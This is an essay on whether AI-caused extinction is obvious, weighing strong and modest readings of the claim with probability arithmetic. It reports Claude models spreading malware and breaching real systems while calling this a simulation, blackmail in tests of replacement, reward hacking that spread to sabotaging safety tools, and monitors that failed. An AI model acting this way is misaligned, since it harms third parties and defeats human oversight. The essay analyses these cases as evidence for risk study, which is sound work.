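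The chance that all the items go right also depends on what they have in common. Suppose that survival needs six things, and that the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. In a competent world each thing goes right 95% of the time, and in an incompetent one 5% of the time. Each then has a 50% chance overall, and someone who multiplied those chances would get a 1.6% chance of survival. The real chance is about 37%, because in a competent world all six usually go right. Optimists can make the same mistake. If catastrophe needs six things and a common cause links them in the same way, its chance is also about 37%, not 1.6%.

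Meeting one requirement may instead make another harder to meet. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of limiting powerful models to governments and trusted companies. This could make some disasters less likely, but it also concentrates power, and spreading AI widely has the opposite problem. If survival required avoiding both dangers, and the chance of avoiding each was 50%, multiplying would give a 25% chance of survival. But if every measure against one danger guaranteed the other, the true chance would be zero.

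## Can the strong reading be held fixed as obvious in its own right?

A defender of the strong reading might say that it needs no bridging premises, because anyone who properly imagines a superintelligence with the wrong goals can see how things will end, just as they can see that the tide will wash away a sandcastle. Yudkowsky's remark that everyone dying is "the obvious thing that would happen" sounds like this view.

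### What the defenders wrote

The remark comes from his March 2023 article in TIME, where the wording around it is more cautious. Yudkowsky calls everyone's death the "most likely result" of building such a system, but the most likely outcome need not be very likely, as when three outcomes have chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. Further down he drops the caution and writes, "If we actually do this, we are all going to die." Two days later he added a note saying flatly that everyone will die if anyone builds a sufficiently powerful AI under anything remotely like present conditions. He allows that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, given careful preparation and new scientific insights.

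MIRI's *The Problem* varies its wording in much the same way. It calls extinction the "expected outcome", then "likely", then the "default outcome", and finally says, "If anyone builds ASI [artificial superintelligence], everyone dies", whether the builder is a company or an army. A few lines later it restores the condition, describing what superintelligence would do against a technical backdrop "at all like the current one".

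Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses the firmest verb, "will die", but applies it only to AI built with current techniques and current understanding. That condition is slightly narrower than the strong reading's. If developers switched to a new method that nobody fully trusted, alignment would still be unsolved, so the strong reading would apply, but the book's sentence might not.

Sigal Samuel, a journalist trained in philosophy, reports in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* that Yudkowsky has put the odds at 99.5% and that Soares told her "above 95 percent". Soares also objects to the word "risk". He told her that people in a car heading for a cliff don't discuss "gravity risk", they stop the car. But a driver who thought there was an even chance of a cliff ahead would also stop, so the analogy supports stopping better than it supports being 95% sure.

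Yudkowsky also wrote, in a 2022 post, that it was "obvious at this point" that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). He was predicting that the strong reading's condition would be met. A person could accept either this prediction or the strong reading without accepting the other.

### Easy calls

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their confidence by distinguishing hard calls from easy ones. When superintelligence will arrive and what the headlines about AI will be in two years are hard calls, and they don't claim to know either. But some outcomes are easy to predict even when their details are impossible to predict. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their example of an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can calculate where each molecule will be in ten minutes, but "all that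 uncertainty adds up to a near-certain prediction" that the ice will melt. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives a chess example, in which people can be sure Stockfish will beat them without knowing which moves it will play. Yudkowsky and Soares think the result of building superintelligence soon is an easy call of this kind.

The distinction answers one common objection. A critic who asks exactly how an AI would kill everyone, and treats a speculative answer as a refutation, has made the same mistake as someone who expects to beat Stockfish because nobody can name its winning move. The distinction also explains why the book's argument isn't meant to depend on its long story about a rogue AI called Sable.

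But the defence works only if nearly all paths end in the same outcome. In *Book Review*, Zvi, who agrees with most of the book, picks out three hard steps in the story: Sable's many copies work together, it gets well ahead of other AI systems, and nobody works out what is happening in time to organise a response. He grants that the scenario would look different if similarly capable systems opposed Sable, though he doesn't expect competition between them to end well for us either. In the comments on *The Problem*, one reader argues that three years of working with near-human systems would make an AI takeover look a third as likely. If so, a 95% chance would fall to about 32%. A prediction that changes this much with the path is unlike the prediction that an ice cube will melt, which holds whether you lower it in gently or throw it in.

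Another commenter answers that nobody can be very confident about what happens between now and superintelligence, and suggests that MIRI talks about "default outcomes" for a similar reason. That is a sensible reason not to forecast the details, but it doesn't justify confidence about the final outcome if the details affect it.

### What makes an easy call easy

It is easy to predict that the ice cube will melt because a known physical law covers the case. Heat flows from hot water to cold ice, and the ice survives in only a vanishingly small share of the possible arrangements of molecules. People have also watched ice melt throughout human history.

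The odds in a lottery are easy to work out because the rules fix them. There are 13,983,816 ways to choose six numbers from 49, and the organisers take care to make each equally likely.

Chess has no law that says who will win, but it has an enormous record of games, which the rating system summarises. If a master has a rating 1,200 points above a novice's, the formula gives the master an expected score (counting a draw as half) of

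> 1 / (1 + 10^(−1200/400)) = 1 / 1.001 ≈ 99.9%

Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found a dozen examples. They include the lottery, Stockfish, human extinction by superhuman AI, and a prediction someone could have made in 1975 that future chess programs wouldn't throw away their queens. One of the predictions failed. In 1972 anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant whose plane broke up in mid-air, would die in the crash, but she survived. One survivor doesn't discredit a prediction that is right 99% of the time, but we would need records of many crashes to know that the figure is 99%.

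Neither kind of support is available in the same form for superintelligence. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* explains that we have no base rate for how often civilisations like ours go extinct, and no way of dividing the possible futures into equally likely cases. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried to get round the first problem by collecting sets of past events that an AI takeover might plausibly resemble. Understandably, he doesn't recommend the results as the final word. New technologies have never wiped out humanity, but the arrival of a more capable human species may have driven several others to extinction, and nobody knows which of these cases superintelligence resembles more.

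A forecaster's own record might help instead. Yudkowsky had a notable success with protein folding. In 2006 he said that a superintelligence could predict the shapes of some carefully chosen proteins, which many people thought was crazy. DeepMind later did much better without one. But in a discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky conceded that the success of the language model GPT-3 was some evidence for Dario Amodei's view over his own, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of it. A few successes and failures may be a reason to listen to someone, but they can't justify 95% confidence in a different and much larger claim.

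The chess comparison also assumes a conflict, because the rules of chess make Stockfish your opponent. It is excellent evidence that a superintelligence would win if it opposed us, but most of the disagreement is about whether it would oppose us. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is much less persuaded that it would decide to. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas humans would start with all the armies and power stations. A master who gives up the queen and both rooks will probably lose to a decent club player. MIRI's *The Problem* replies that real life offers far more options than a chessboard, so a cleverer player should have an even bigger advantage.

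### Could there ever be a record?

Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, raises a difficulty about collecting evidence that an AI is safe. Some religious philosophers, the sceptical theists, deny that suffering which seems pointless is probably pointless, because God may have reasons that humans can't understand. Danaher finds a similar argument in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Critics had suggested testing an AI in a sealed environment until everyone was satisfied it was friendly. Bostrom replied that an unfriendly AI would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, which he called a treacherous turn.

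How much this undermines the tests depends on how good the pretence is. Suppose that a system has a 90% chance of being unfriendly. If unfriendly systems always pass the tests, a pass leaves the chance at 90%. If they pass only 60% of the time and friendly ones always pass, it falls to

> (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 84%

So a defender of the strong reading can't hold both that unfriendly systems would often give themselves away and that good behaviour is no evidence. If unfriendly systems could pretend perfectly, good behaviour would be no evidence for or against the strong reading, and confidence in it would have to rest on something other than the systems' record.

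### The defenders' answer

A first case can be easy to judge if the theory is good enough. In August 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested that design. The physicists had measured how neutrons behave in uranium and were confident the bomb would work.

The defenders think they have a theory too. MIRI's list of ten basic reasons for expecting ruin includes a thought experiment about all the plans that would succeed at some extremely difficult project, such as simulating a human brain on a computer. Carrying out one of these plans at random would very probably kill everyone, because most plans that succeed at something so hard gather resources and remove threats on the way. According to the list, today's training methods produce something closer to a random plan than to one that a civilisation of brilliant humans would write. On this view, the danger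 is simple enough to fit in a tweet, while survival is complicated because it needs many things to go right.

The defenders also reply to the objection that the future is too uncertain for such confidence. A lottery ticket will either win or lose, but that doesn't give it a 50% chance of winning. *The Problem*, by MIRI's researchers, applies the same reasoning to AI and argues that most of the tickets humanity could draw are losing ones.

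They are right that ignorance doesn't make the odds even. But counting tickets gives the odds only if each is equally likely to come up, and Thorstad found the same gap in the power-seeking theorems. Nearly all strings of a hundred letters are gibberish, yet a language model writes a readable sentence almost every time, because its training steers it towards the tiny share that make sense. The defenders would answer that developers can check a sentence by reading it, whereas a clever system can pretend to have good goals. That difference is real and may be decisive, but it changes the question from how many bad goals there are to how well developers can detect them. Nobody has measurements of that comparable to those the bomb's designers had.

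The same list also calls it "lethal" to refuse to worry about AI until experiments have proved it dangerous. That is sound advice about when to start worrying, but a lack of experimental evidence doesn't justify near-certainty about the danger.

### Can anyone know it without the argument?

Yudkowsky needed arguments, mostly his own, to accept the strong reading, whereas Moore needed none to believe that he had hands. Samuel reports that Yudkowsky started out wanting to speed up the creation of superintelligence and came to his present view only after studying AI more closely. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the need for reasoning in their book, where they write that the outcome can be an easy call "with enough background knowledge and careful reasoning".

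Many things are obvious only to people with the right background. A radiologist may see at a glance a fracture that a patient can't see. We trust her judgment because other radiologists usually see the same fracture, and because a later operation can show whether it was there. If radiologists regularly disagreed, one who found a fracture obvious might still be right, but she would have to show where it was.

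People who know the case for the strong reading well regularly disagree. Zvi agrees with nearly all of the book's reasoning but would still add "probably" before "dies". Kraus thinks the case rests on unsettled questions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book should be full of evidence for the claim in its title and isn't, though they are hardly neutral, since they say their critics expect their work to destroy the world. The figures that MIRI's researchers quote from Hinton and Leike as evidence of the danger don't reach 95% either. Leike's range stops at 90%, and Hinton said only "more than 50%". Neither figure assumes that alignment is unsolved, however, and both might be higher if they did.

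None of this shows that the strong reading is false. Some dissenters may have misunderstood the argument or not want its conclusion to be true. But a defender who says so is explaining away disagreement from people who have read the same books, which nobody has to do to defend the claim that hands exist.

The strong reading does little better on the other tests for a Moorean datum. It is hard to state without technical ideas, since someone who has never heard of alignment can't say what has to be solved. People with no theory don't seem to arrive at it on their own. Yudkowsky was cheered to hear that outsiders who learn about the danger often respond, "maybe we should not build AGI, then", but the modest reading is enough to explain that response. Someone who gave up the strong reading by going from 97% to 60% could also keep nearly all their other beliefs, including the belief that governments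 should ban superintelligence.

Samuel compares the debate to the drawing that looks like a duck one moment and a rabbit the next. She found the book's argument persuasive while she was reading it, but when she turned to people who think AI is a normal technology, their account seemed just as complete. If each account seems obvious to someone immersed in it, that feeling is poor evidence for either.

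How sure would someone need to be of the argument itself? Suppose that loss of control is 99% likely if the argument is sound, and that there is an even chance of it if there is a mistake somewhere. Let r be the chance that the argument is sound. To reach 95% overall, a person needs

> 0.99 × r + 0.50 × (1 − r) ≥ 0.95

which means that r must be at least about 0.92. To reach Yudkowsky's 99.5%, r would have to be at least 0.99, even if a sound argument made the outcome completely certain. The author of MIRI's ten reasons considers the possibility of an "invisible error of reasoning" that spoils many arguments at once, and has some sympathy with people who worry about it. He is "not totally confident" that things will go badly, and calls the situation extremely dire but not hopeless.

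### When "solved" makes it true by definition

One version of the strong reading really is obvious. Suppose that "alignment is solved" just means that the AI doesn't take control. Then "alignment is unsolved" means that it does, and the strong reading becomes the claim that humans will lose control if AI takes control. In symbols, if S is the solution and L is the loss, S is simply "not L", and

> P(L | not S) = P(L | L) = 1

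No one could dispute this or learn anything from it. It doesn't even suggest that building superintelligence is a bad idea, because it would still be true if AI systems never took control of anything.

I doubt that anyone defends this version on purpose.

It is easy to make the strong reading true by definition without meaning to, though. MIRI's *The Problem* claims in one of its headings that building superintelligences with "the wrong goals" would be lethally dangerous. If "wrong" means "such that a superintelligence with those goals would kill us", the heading is true by definition. It goes on to argue that most unintended goals would be wrong in this sense, but a reader who finds the heading obvious may be agreeing only with the definition.

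The word "superintelligence" can have the same effect. MIRI's definition already includes military superiority, so it is unsurprising that a superintelligence would win a war. It isn't obvious that the first dangerous systems will fit the definition.

The strong reading is a substantive claim only if "solved" is defined so that we can describe a case in which alignment is unsolved and humans still keep control. The table compares four definitions.

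| "Alignment is solved" means that | The strong reading then claims that | Is the claim obvious? |
|---|---|---|
| the AI does not take control | if AI takes control, humans lose control | yes, but it is empty |
| the system has exactly the goals its makers intended | almost any departure from those goals costs humans control | no, since some departures may be harmless |
| somebody has a method that reliably gives a superintelligence the intended goals | without such a method, developers almost never succeed by luck or by a partly reliable method, and almost never contain their failures | no |
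| scientists agree that building it is safe | if they don't yet agree, building it almost always ends in loss of control | no, since agreement may come long after a working method |

The third definition is the most useful. It is close to that of MIRI, which defines alignment as the set of technical problems involved in "robustly directing" superintelligent systems at intended objectives. The fourth resembles MIRI's advice not to build superintelligence before there is a scientific consensus that we would survive it. That may be a good rule for deciding when to build, but it is a poor definition of "solved", because a method can work before scientists agree that it does.

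On the third definition, a case that counts against the strong reading is easy to describe. A company trains a superintelligence with a method that works about half the time, and this time it works. Humans are still in charge, even though alignment was unsolved. People have often succeeded at things they didn't understand. Edward Jenner, for example, vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, about a century before anyone discovered viruses.

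Yudkowsky and Soares have a serious answer. Jenner could start with one patient and learn from his mistakes, but AI developers can test their ideas only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the ideas then have to work the first time on a system powerful enough to do so. This may well be why half-understood methods would fail. But the argument depends on how different the powerful system is from the weaker ones and how well a method carries over between them, and a person can't settle either question by thinking about what "unsolved" means.

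### A conclusion or a premise

Someone can reasonably be very confident of a conclusion they had to argue for, and can sometimes even hold it fixed. A person who has checked a proof of Pythagoras's theorem can dismiss a supposed counterexample before finding the error in it, because thousands of other people have checked the proof too. The trouble with treating the strong reading as a fixed point is that the argument for it is much less secure than that proof, with several steps that informed people dispute.

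An accountant may be confident of the total of a column of figures. But if a colleague questions one of the entries, the accountant can't defend it by saying that the total would otherwise be wrong. The total depends on the entry, so the accountant has to find the receipt.

Likewise, suppose a critic argues that partly reliable training would usually make a superintelligence care about people enough to leave them in charge. A defender who reached the strong reading by argument can reply that this concern wouldn't last as systems went from weak to powerful, and can stay 97% confident if that reply is good enough. But a defender who says the critic must be wrong because everyone knows how this ends is assuming the conclusion the critic disputes.

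## How far does evidence from existing AI systems move each reading?

Observation can overturn a belief that philosophy alone might never change. Atomic physics, for example, overturned the belief that a brick is solid, though Rinard thinks scientists rely on philosophical principles as well as observation. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, but since 2025 researchers have watched less capable agents misbehave, first in simulated offices and more recently on real websites. People who disagree about the danger cite the same results.

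### From 5% to 95%

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a rash appears in 80% of people with an illness and 10% of people without it, its likelihood ratio is 8. Bayes' theorem is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that the hypothesis is true divided by the chance that it is false:

> odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

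Take the hypothesis that humans would lose control if somebody built superhuman agents with alignment unsolved, and count that loss as a catastrophe so that both readings fit on one scale. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 95% is odds of 19 to 1. To get from one to the other, a person needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of

> (0.95 / 0.05) ÷ (0.05 / 0.95) = 19 × 19 = 361

A single observation that strong could have at most a 1 in 361 chance, or about 0.28%, of occurring if humans were going to stay in charge. Weaker observations can add up, because the ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Nine observations with a ratio of 2 each would be more than enough.

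The 5% is only the floor of the modest reading, and many people who accept that reading start higher.

| Starting probability | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 361 |
| 10% | 171 |
| 26% (from two of Carlsmith's 2021 premises) | 54 |
| 50% | 19 |
| 80% | 4.75 |

Not all of this evidence has to come from experiments. Someone convinced by the argument from instrumental convergence may put the probability that humans lose control at 80% before looking at any AI system, and would then need very little experimental evidence. By the same arithmetic, to fall from 95% to 5%, a person would need evidence 361 times more probable if humans keep control than if they lose it.

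### Beetles and governments

Some people doubt that tests of current models bear on the question at all. They think the details of today's systems help predict a far smarter one about as little as a beetle's neurons help predict a government. Governments consist of people, whose brains consist of neurons, but a biologist who had mapped every neuron in a beetle still couldn't predict whether parliament would raise taxes. If the comparison is right, nearly everything researchers see in a current model has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

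That would apply to alarming results as much as to reassuring ones. A person who uses the beetle example to dismiss one model's good behaviour can't then offer another model's bad behaviour as evidence of doom, so their confidence has to come from general arguments about capable agents.

Evidence from existing AI systems probably does change many people's estimates of the danger. In the comments on *AI Doomerism in 1879*, one person argued that if a Victorian novelist could anticipate the case for doom, the details of modern machine learning can't be what mainly persuades people that doom is probable. Another replied that by the same logic, the Wright brothers' confidence in their aeroplane couldn't have rested on technical details, because Leonardo da Vinci had believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics. The reply is fair, since an old idea can gain new evidence. But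 the person who made it also said that looking at real AI systems had moderately lowered their estimate of the danger.

Other researchers expect the lessons of current models to apply to future ones, because companies will probably build those by extending the methods they use now. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and was about to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) treats that year's incidents as an early sign of a much larger problem and expects "much worse to come" if progress continues at this pace and companies don't give safety a higher priority.

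The beetle comparison works much better when the two systems are far apart than when they are close. Last year's model is a decent guide to this year's, since the same company trained both in similar ways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that the company's present models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive hidden misalignment. It also lists a limit of that argument, which is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A superintelligence may be many model generations away, and each generation weakens the inference. So results from current models deserve some weight, but a result with a likelihood ratio of 10 for the next model might have a ratio of only 2 for a superintelligence.

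### Trouble on the real internet

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites during tests and the company's own use. It sorts the cases into four kinds: exploiting a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction on data, and getting around limits on the model's own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects, and it restricted internet access during testing.

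Someone who held only the modest reading would expect roughly these findings. If developers are unsure what goals their agents have, the agents will sometimes do things the developers didn't want. Someone who held the strong reading would expect the same, so the report's likelihood ratio between the two readings is close to 1.

Four earlier incidents were more serious. In each, Anthropic asked a model to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used what it gained to get into a real security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

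Anthropic first took that reasoning at face value, but later decided this was a mistake. Its researchers edited the model's input to make it clearer that the internet was real, then re-ran the model from points partway through the incident. The model acknowledged more often that it might harm someone, but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic called the problem biased reasoning and recklessness. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other incident as bad.

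In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the same model was deliberately given internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended limits and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%.

One detail of the Mythos 5 incident looks a lot like instrumental convergence. The model tried to get money, which nobody had told it to do, to pay for something that would help with its task. In Thorstad's terms, this is a small example of Goal Pursuit, in which an agent pursues something because it is useful. It is far from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since the money was for an exercise somebody had set the model. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had goals beyond its task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had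 done.

That gives critics of the strong reading some support, but not much. A defender would reply that a model this weak has little to gain from wider ambitions, and that a much more capable one would hide the evidence.

The failures of oversight matter more for the strong reading, which is true only if people's safeguards fail almost every time. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. When the company later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the reasoning that everything was simulated. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. A critic of the strong reading can cite that success, though a defender can reply that Anthropic tested these monitors against incidents it already knew about.

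### What misbehaviour can and cannot show

A simple calculation shows why even serious misbehaviour adds so little support to the strong reading. Suppose building superhuman agents with alignment unsolved could have three outcomes. Training might give the agents harmless goals nearly every time. It might often go wrong, but people catch or survive the failures. Or it might often go wrong and humans lose control. The starting probabilities and the chances in the middle column are invented, but someone near the 5% floor might choose similar numbers.

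| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of seeing serious misbehaviour in current models | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training nearly always gives harmless goals | 45% | 10% | 8% |
| Training often goes wrong, but humans keep control | 50% | 90% | 83% |
| Training often goes wrong, and humans lose control | 5% | 95% | 9% |

The misbehaviour nearly rules out the idea that training reliably works by itself, and it raises the chance of losing control from 5% to about 9%, a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.8. Even if further incidents ruled out that idea completely, the chance of losing control would stay below 10%, unless the incidents were noticeably more probable in a world where humans lose control than in one where they cope.

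The 2026 incidents are good evidence for the modest reading but poor evidence for the strong one. They count against the view that AI systems would simply do as they were told.

A result from November 2025 may be slightly stronger evidence. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on an Anthropic paper about reward hacking, which is getting a high score in training by cheating. Researchers trained a model in some of the real coding environments used to develop Claude, and it learned to cheat. It went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do any of these things.

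This result is more likely if the strong reading is true, because that reading depends on bad goals emerging easily from ordinary training, and here a narrow fault seems to have spread into a much broader one. But experiments like this would also occur in a world where people usually catch their mistakes, and people did catch this one. A likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the strong reading would be generous, and it would raise someone's probability for that reading from 9% to about 17%.

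### Results that favour the optimists

The best-known AI misbehaviour of 2025 was blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in tests set in a simulated company. The model learned that it might be replaced or that its instructions conflicted with the company's aims. The Jerusalem Post reports that it resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios. In one run, it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair.

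According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models. If so, developers succeeded in finding an alarming tendency, working out where it probably came from and training it away. That is some evidence that humans will keep control of AI.

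The difference isn't large, because a defender of the strong reading can expect developers to fix known problems in systems that can't resist. A follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog also describes four new kinds of failure in test scenarios, including agents altering records and concealing a code change.

Newer models also did better in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic thinks changes to its training probably explain part of the improvement, and found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

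According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they can tell when someone is testing them. Better training would favour the optimists, while better recognition of tests would slightly favour the pessimists, since a treacherous turn requires a model to behave well only under observation. Until the disagreement is settled, the fall from 80% to 30% should change people's views less than such a large drop otherwise would.

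Another optimistic result concerns what kind of mistakes models make. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety tests, and divided the errors into two parts. Bias is the part that goes consistently in one direction, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They then measured

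> incoherence = variance / total error

Intelligibberish (2026), a blog critical of the paper's conclusion, reports that incoherence came to dominate as tasks got harder and the models reasoned for longer. The paper suggests that future AI disasters may resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a bad goal. That would count against the strong reading, which depends on agents that pursue bad goals competently, but not against the modest reading, since an industrial accident can be a catastrophe.

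Intelligibberish calls the optimistic conclusion dangerously premature, and a good reason to agree is that random errors on hard tasks may show only that the tasks were too hard. A chess beginner, for example, makes different blunders in every game but is trying to win all of them. Amodei rejects the pessimists' picture of an AI with a single narrow goal, but expects systems to become more coherent over long periods as they improve, because longer tasks require it.

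### METR's review

Anthropic claimed in its August report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

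The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

The review's finding of low risk would have been evidence against the strong reading if the risk had been low because alignment training worked. But the reason was the systems' limited capability. Both readings are about agents more capable than humans, and both allow that less capable ones may be fairly safe. The finding is therefore about equally likely under either reading, which means a likelihood ratio of about 1.

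The same applies to any series of such findings. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had already put the risk from that summer's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". If both reassuring findings are due to the models' limited capability, they don't show what will happen once models are more capable.

The limits may not last long. Anthropic gave METR much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risks of using AI to speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

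### Evidence that would separate the readings

Both readings predict that developers will find faults in their models, but they differ over whether the repairs will still work once the models are more capable than the people repairing them. The most useful tests would therefore check whether a repair keeps working through several generations of increasingly capable models, in situations the models can't tell from real use.

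Suppose a repair holds through a large jump in capability 90% of the time if humans are going to keep control, and 30% of the time if they are going to lose it. Each success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3 for losing control. Five independent successes would give 1/243, enough to lower somebody's probability that humans lose control from 95% to about 7%. Failures would be more informative, because each has a ratio of 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. Three independent failures would give 343, enough to raise that probability from 5% to almost 95%.

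Nobody has a series of results like this yet. The end of the blackmail looks like a success, and the drop from 80% to 30% may be a partial one, but neither repair has been tested across anything like the jump from current models to superhuman ones. Successive repairs by one company using similar methods would also be far from independent of each other.

A defender of the strong reading may expect repairs to fail only once a system is able to take over. Repairs might then hold 80% of the time before that point even if humans will eventually lose control, and each success would have a ratio of only 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. Someone who starts at 95% would need about fifty independent successes to reach 5%. This position is coherent, but it also makes earlier failures less probable, so each failure would have a ratio of 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 instead of 7.

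### What would change people's minds

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that there was a decent chance that much more significant action would eventually be justified, but that this would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", specific enough for governments to write rules that might work. Somebody could meet this condition for supporting stronger policies without getting anywhere near 95%. The worst incidents involving Anthropic's models came to light later that year. In its assessment of them, the company supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing the development of the most advanced AI, partly to give safety research time to keep up.

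MIRI's call for a scientific consensus before anyone builds superintelligence doesn't specify which results from current models should lower an estimate of the danger from 95% to 60%. Yudkowsky did accept GPT-3's success as evidence against one of his views, but that view was about how AI would progress. He also argues that nobody can safely test ideas on the system that matters, which gives him a reason to discount most reassuring results.

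He is entitled to discount them, as long as he discounts the alarming ones to match. Say that before any tests, somebody is 95% sure that humans would lose control and thinks there is a 90% chance that models will misbehave. If misbehaviour would raise their estimate to 96%, good behaviour would have to lower it to 86%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average out at the original one:

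> 0.90 × 96% + 0.10 × 86% = 95%

Anyone who would have dismissed good behaviour as pretence and stayed at 95% must also stay at 95% after the blackmail and the break-ins.

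## Do proponents slide from the modest reading to the strong one, and when would it matter?

Some critics think that proponents get from 5% to 95% without further evidence or premises, by switching readings as the conversation requires. Proponents, they say, claim that AI will kill everyone until somebody objects, and then claim that it would surely be reckless to call such a machine safe. This is an accusation about how people argue, so checking it requires looking at what particular people have written.

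### The tower and the land around it

Philosophers call this manoeuvre a motte-and-bailey. Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named it after a kind of medieval castle. The bailey was desirable land that was hard to defend, and the motte was a dark, dank stone tower. People retreated to the tower when they were attacked and moved back out when the attackers gave up. In an argument, the bailey is the bold claim that somebody wants to make, and the motte is the dull one that they can defend.

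Shackel's targets were postmodernists. One was the literary theorist Stanley Fish, who defended sociologists of science against the charge that they denied the existence of a world independent of human beings. Fish replied that of course the world is real, and that only the vocabularies people use to describe it are socially constructed. Shackel's examples also include Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, who called their book *The Social Construction of Reality* although they explained early in it that they meant the social construction of belief. Scott Alexander helped to popularise Shackel's term on his blog, Slate Star Codex, and restated it there in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014).

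The simplest kind of motte-and-bailey is what Shackel calls a Troll's Truism, a single ambiguous sentence with one meaning that is trivial but true and another that is exciting but false. "Smarter-than-human AI is obviously dangerous" resembles one because people use it for both the modest and the strong reading. It doesn't fully fit the definition, because the modest reading is far from trivial and nobody has shown that the strong one is false.

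Shackel also writes that diagnosing a philosophical doctrine as a motte-and-bailey is "invariably fatal" to it. *a motte and bailey ambiguity* (2016), a blog post, describes this as one of his stronger claims, complicated by obscurities in his discussion. It does seem too strong. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that smoking will kill him, but when questioned defends only the claim that smoking is bad for him. Smoking may still kill him. Catching someone in a motte-and-bailey shows that they haven't defended the bold claim, but it could still be true, and somebody else may have defended it properly.

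### What would prove a slide

Suppose a campaigner tells a parliamentary committee that governments must bomb any data centre that trains a very large model, because superintelligence will certainly kill everyone. A member asks how she can be certain. She answers that anybody can see the danger in building something cleverer than ourselves, and once the member agrees, she repeats her call for bombing. This is a motte-and-bailey, because within a single argument the same person defends only the modest reading but draws a conclusion that needs the strong one.

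Now suppose she puts the danger at 95%, but adds that even someone who puts it at 5% should want companies to test their models before release. This isn't a retreat, because she pairs the lower number with a smaller demand. Barristers often argue this way, saying that their client wasn't there and that even if he was, he acted in self-defence. She could even argue that a 5% risk justifies the bombing. That case would be much harder to make, but she would be arguing it openly, so the committee could assess it.

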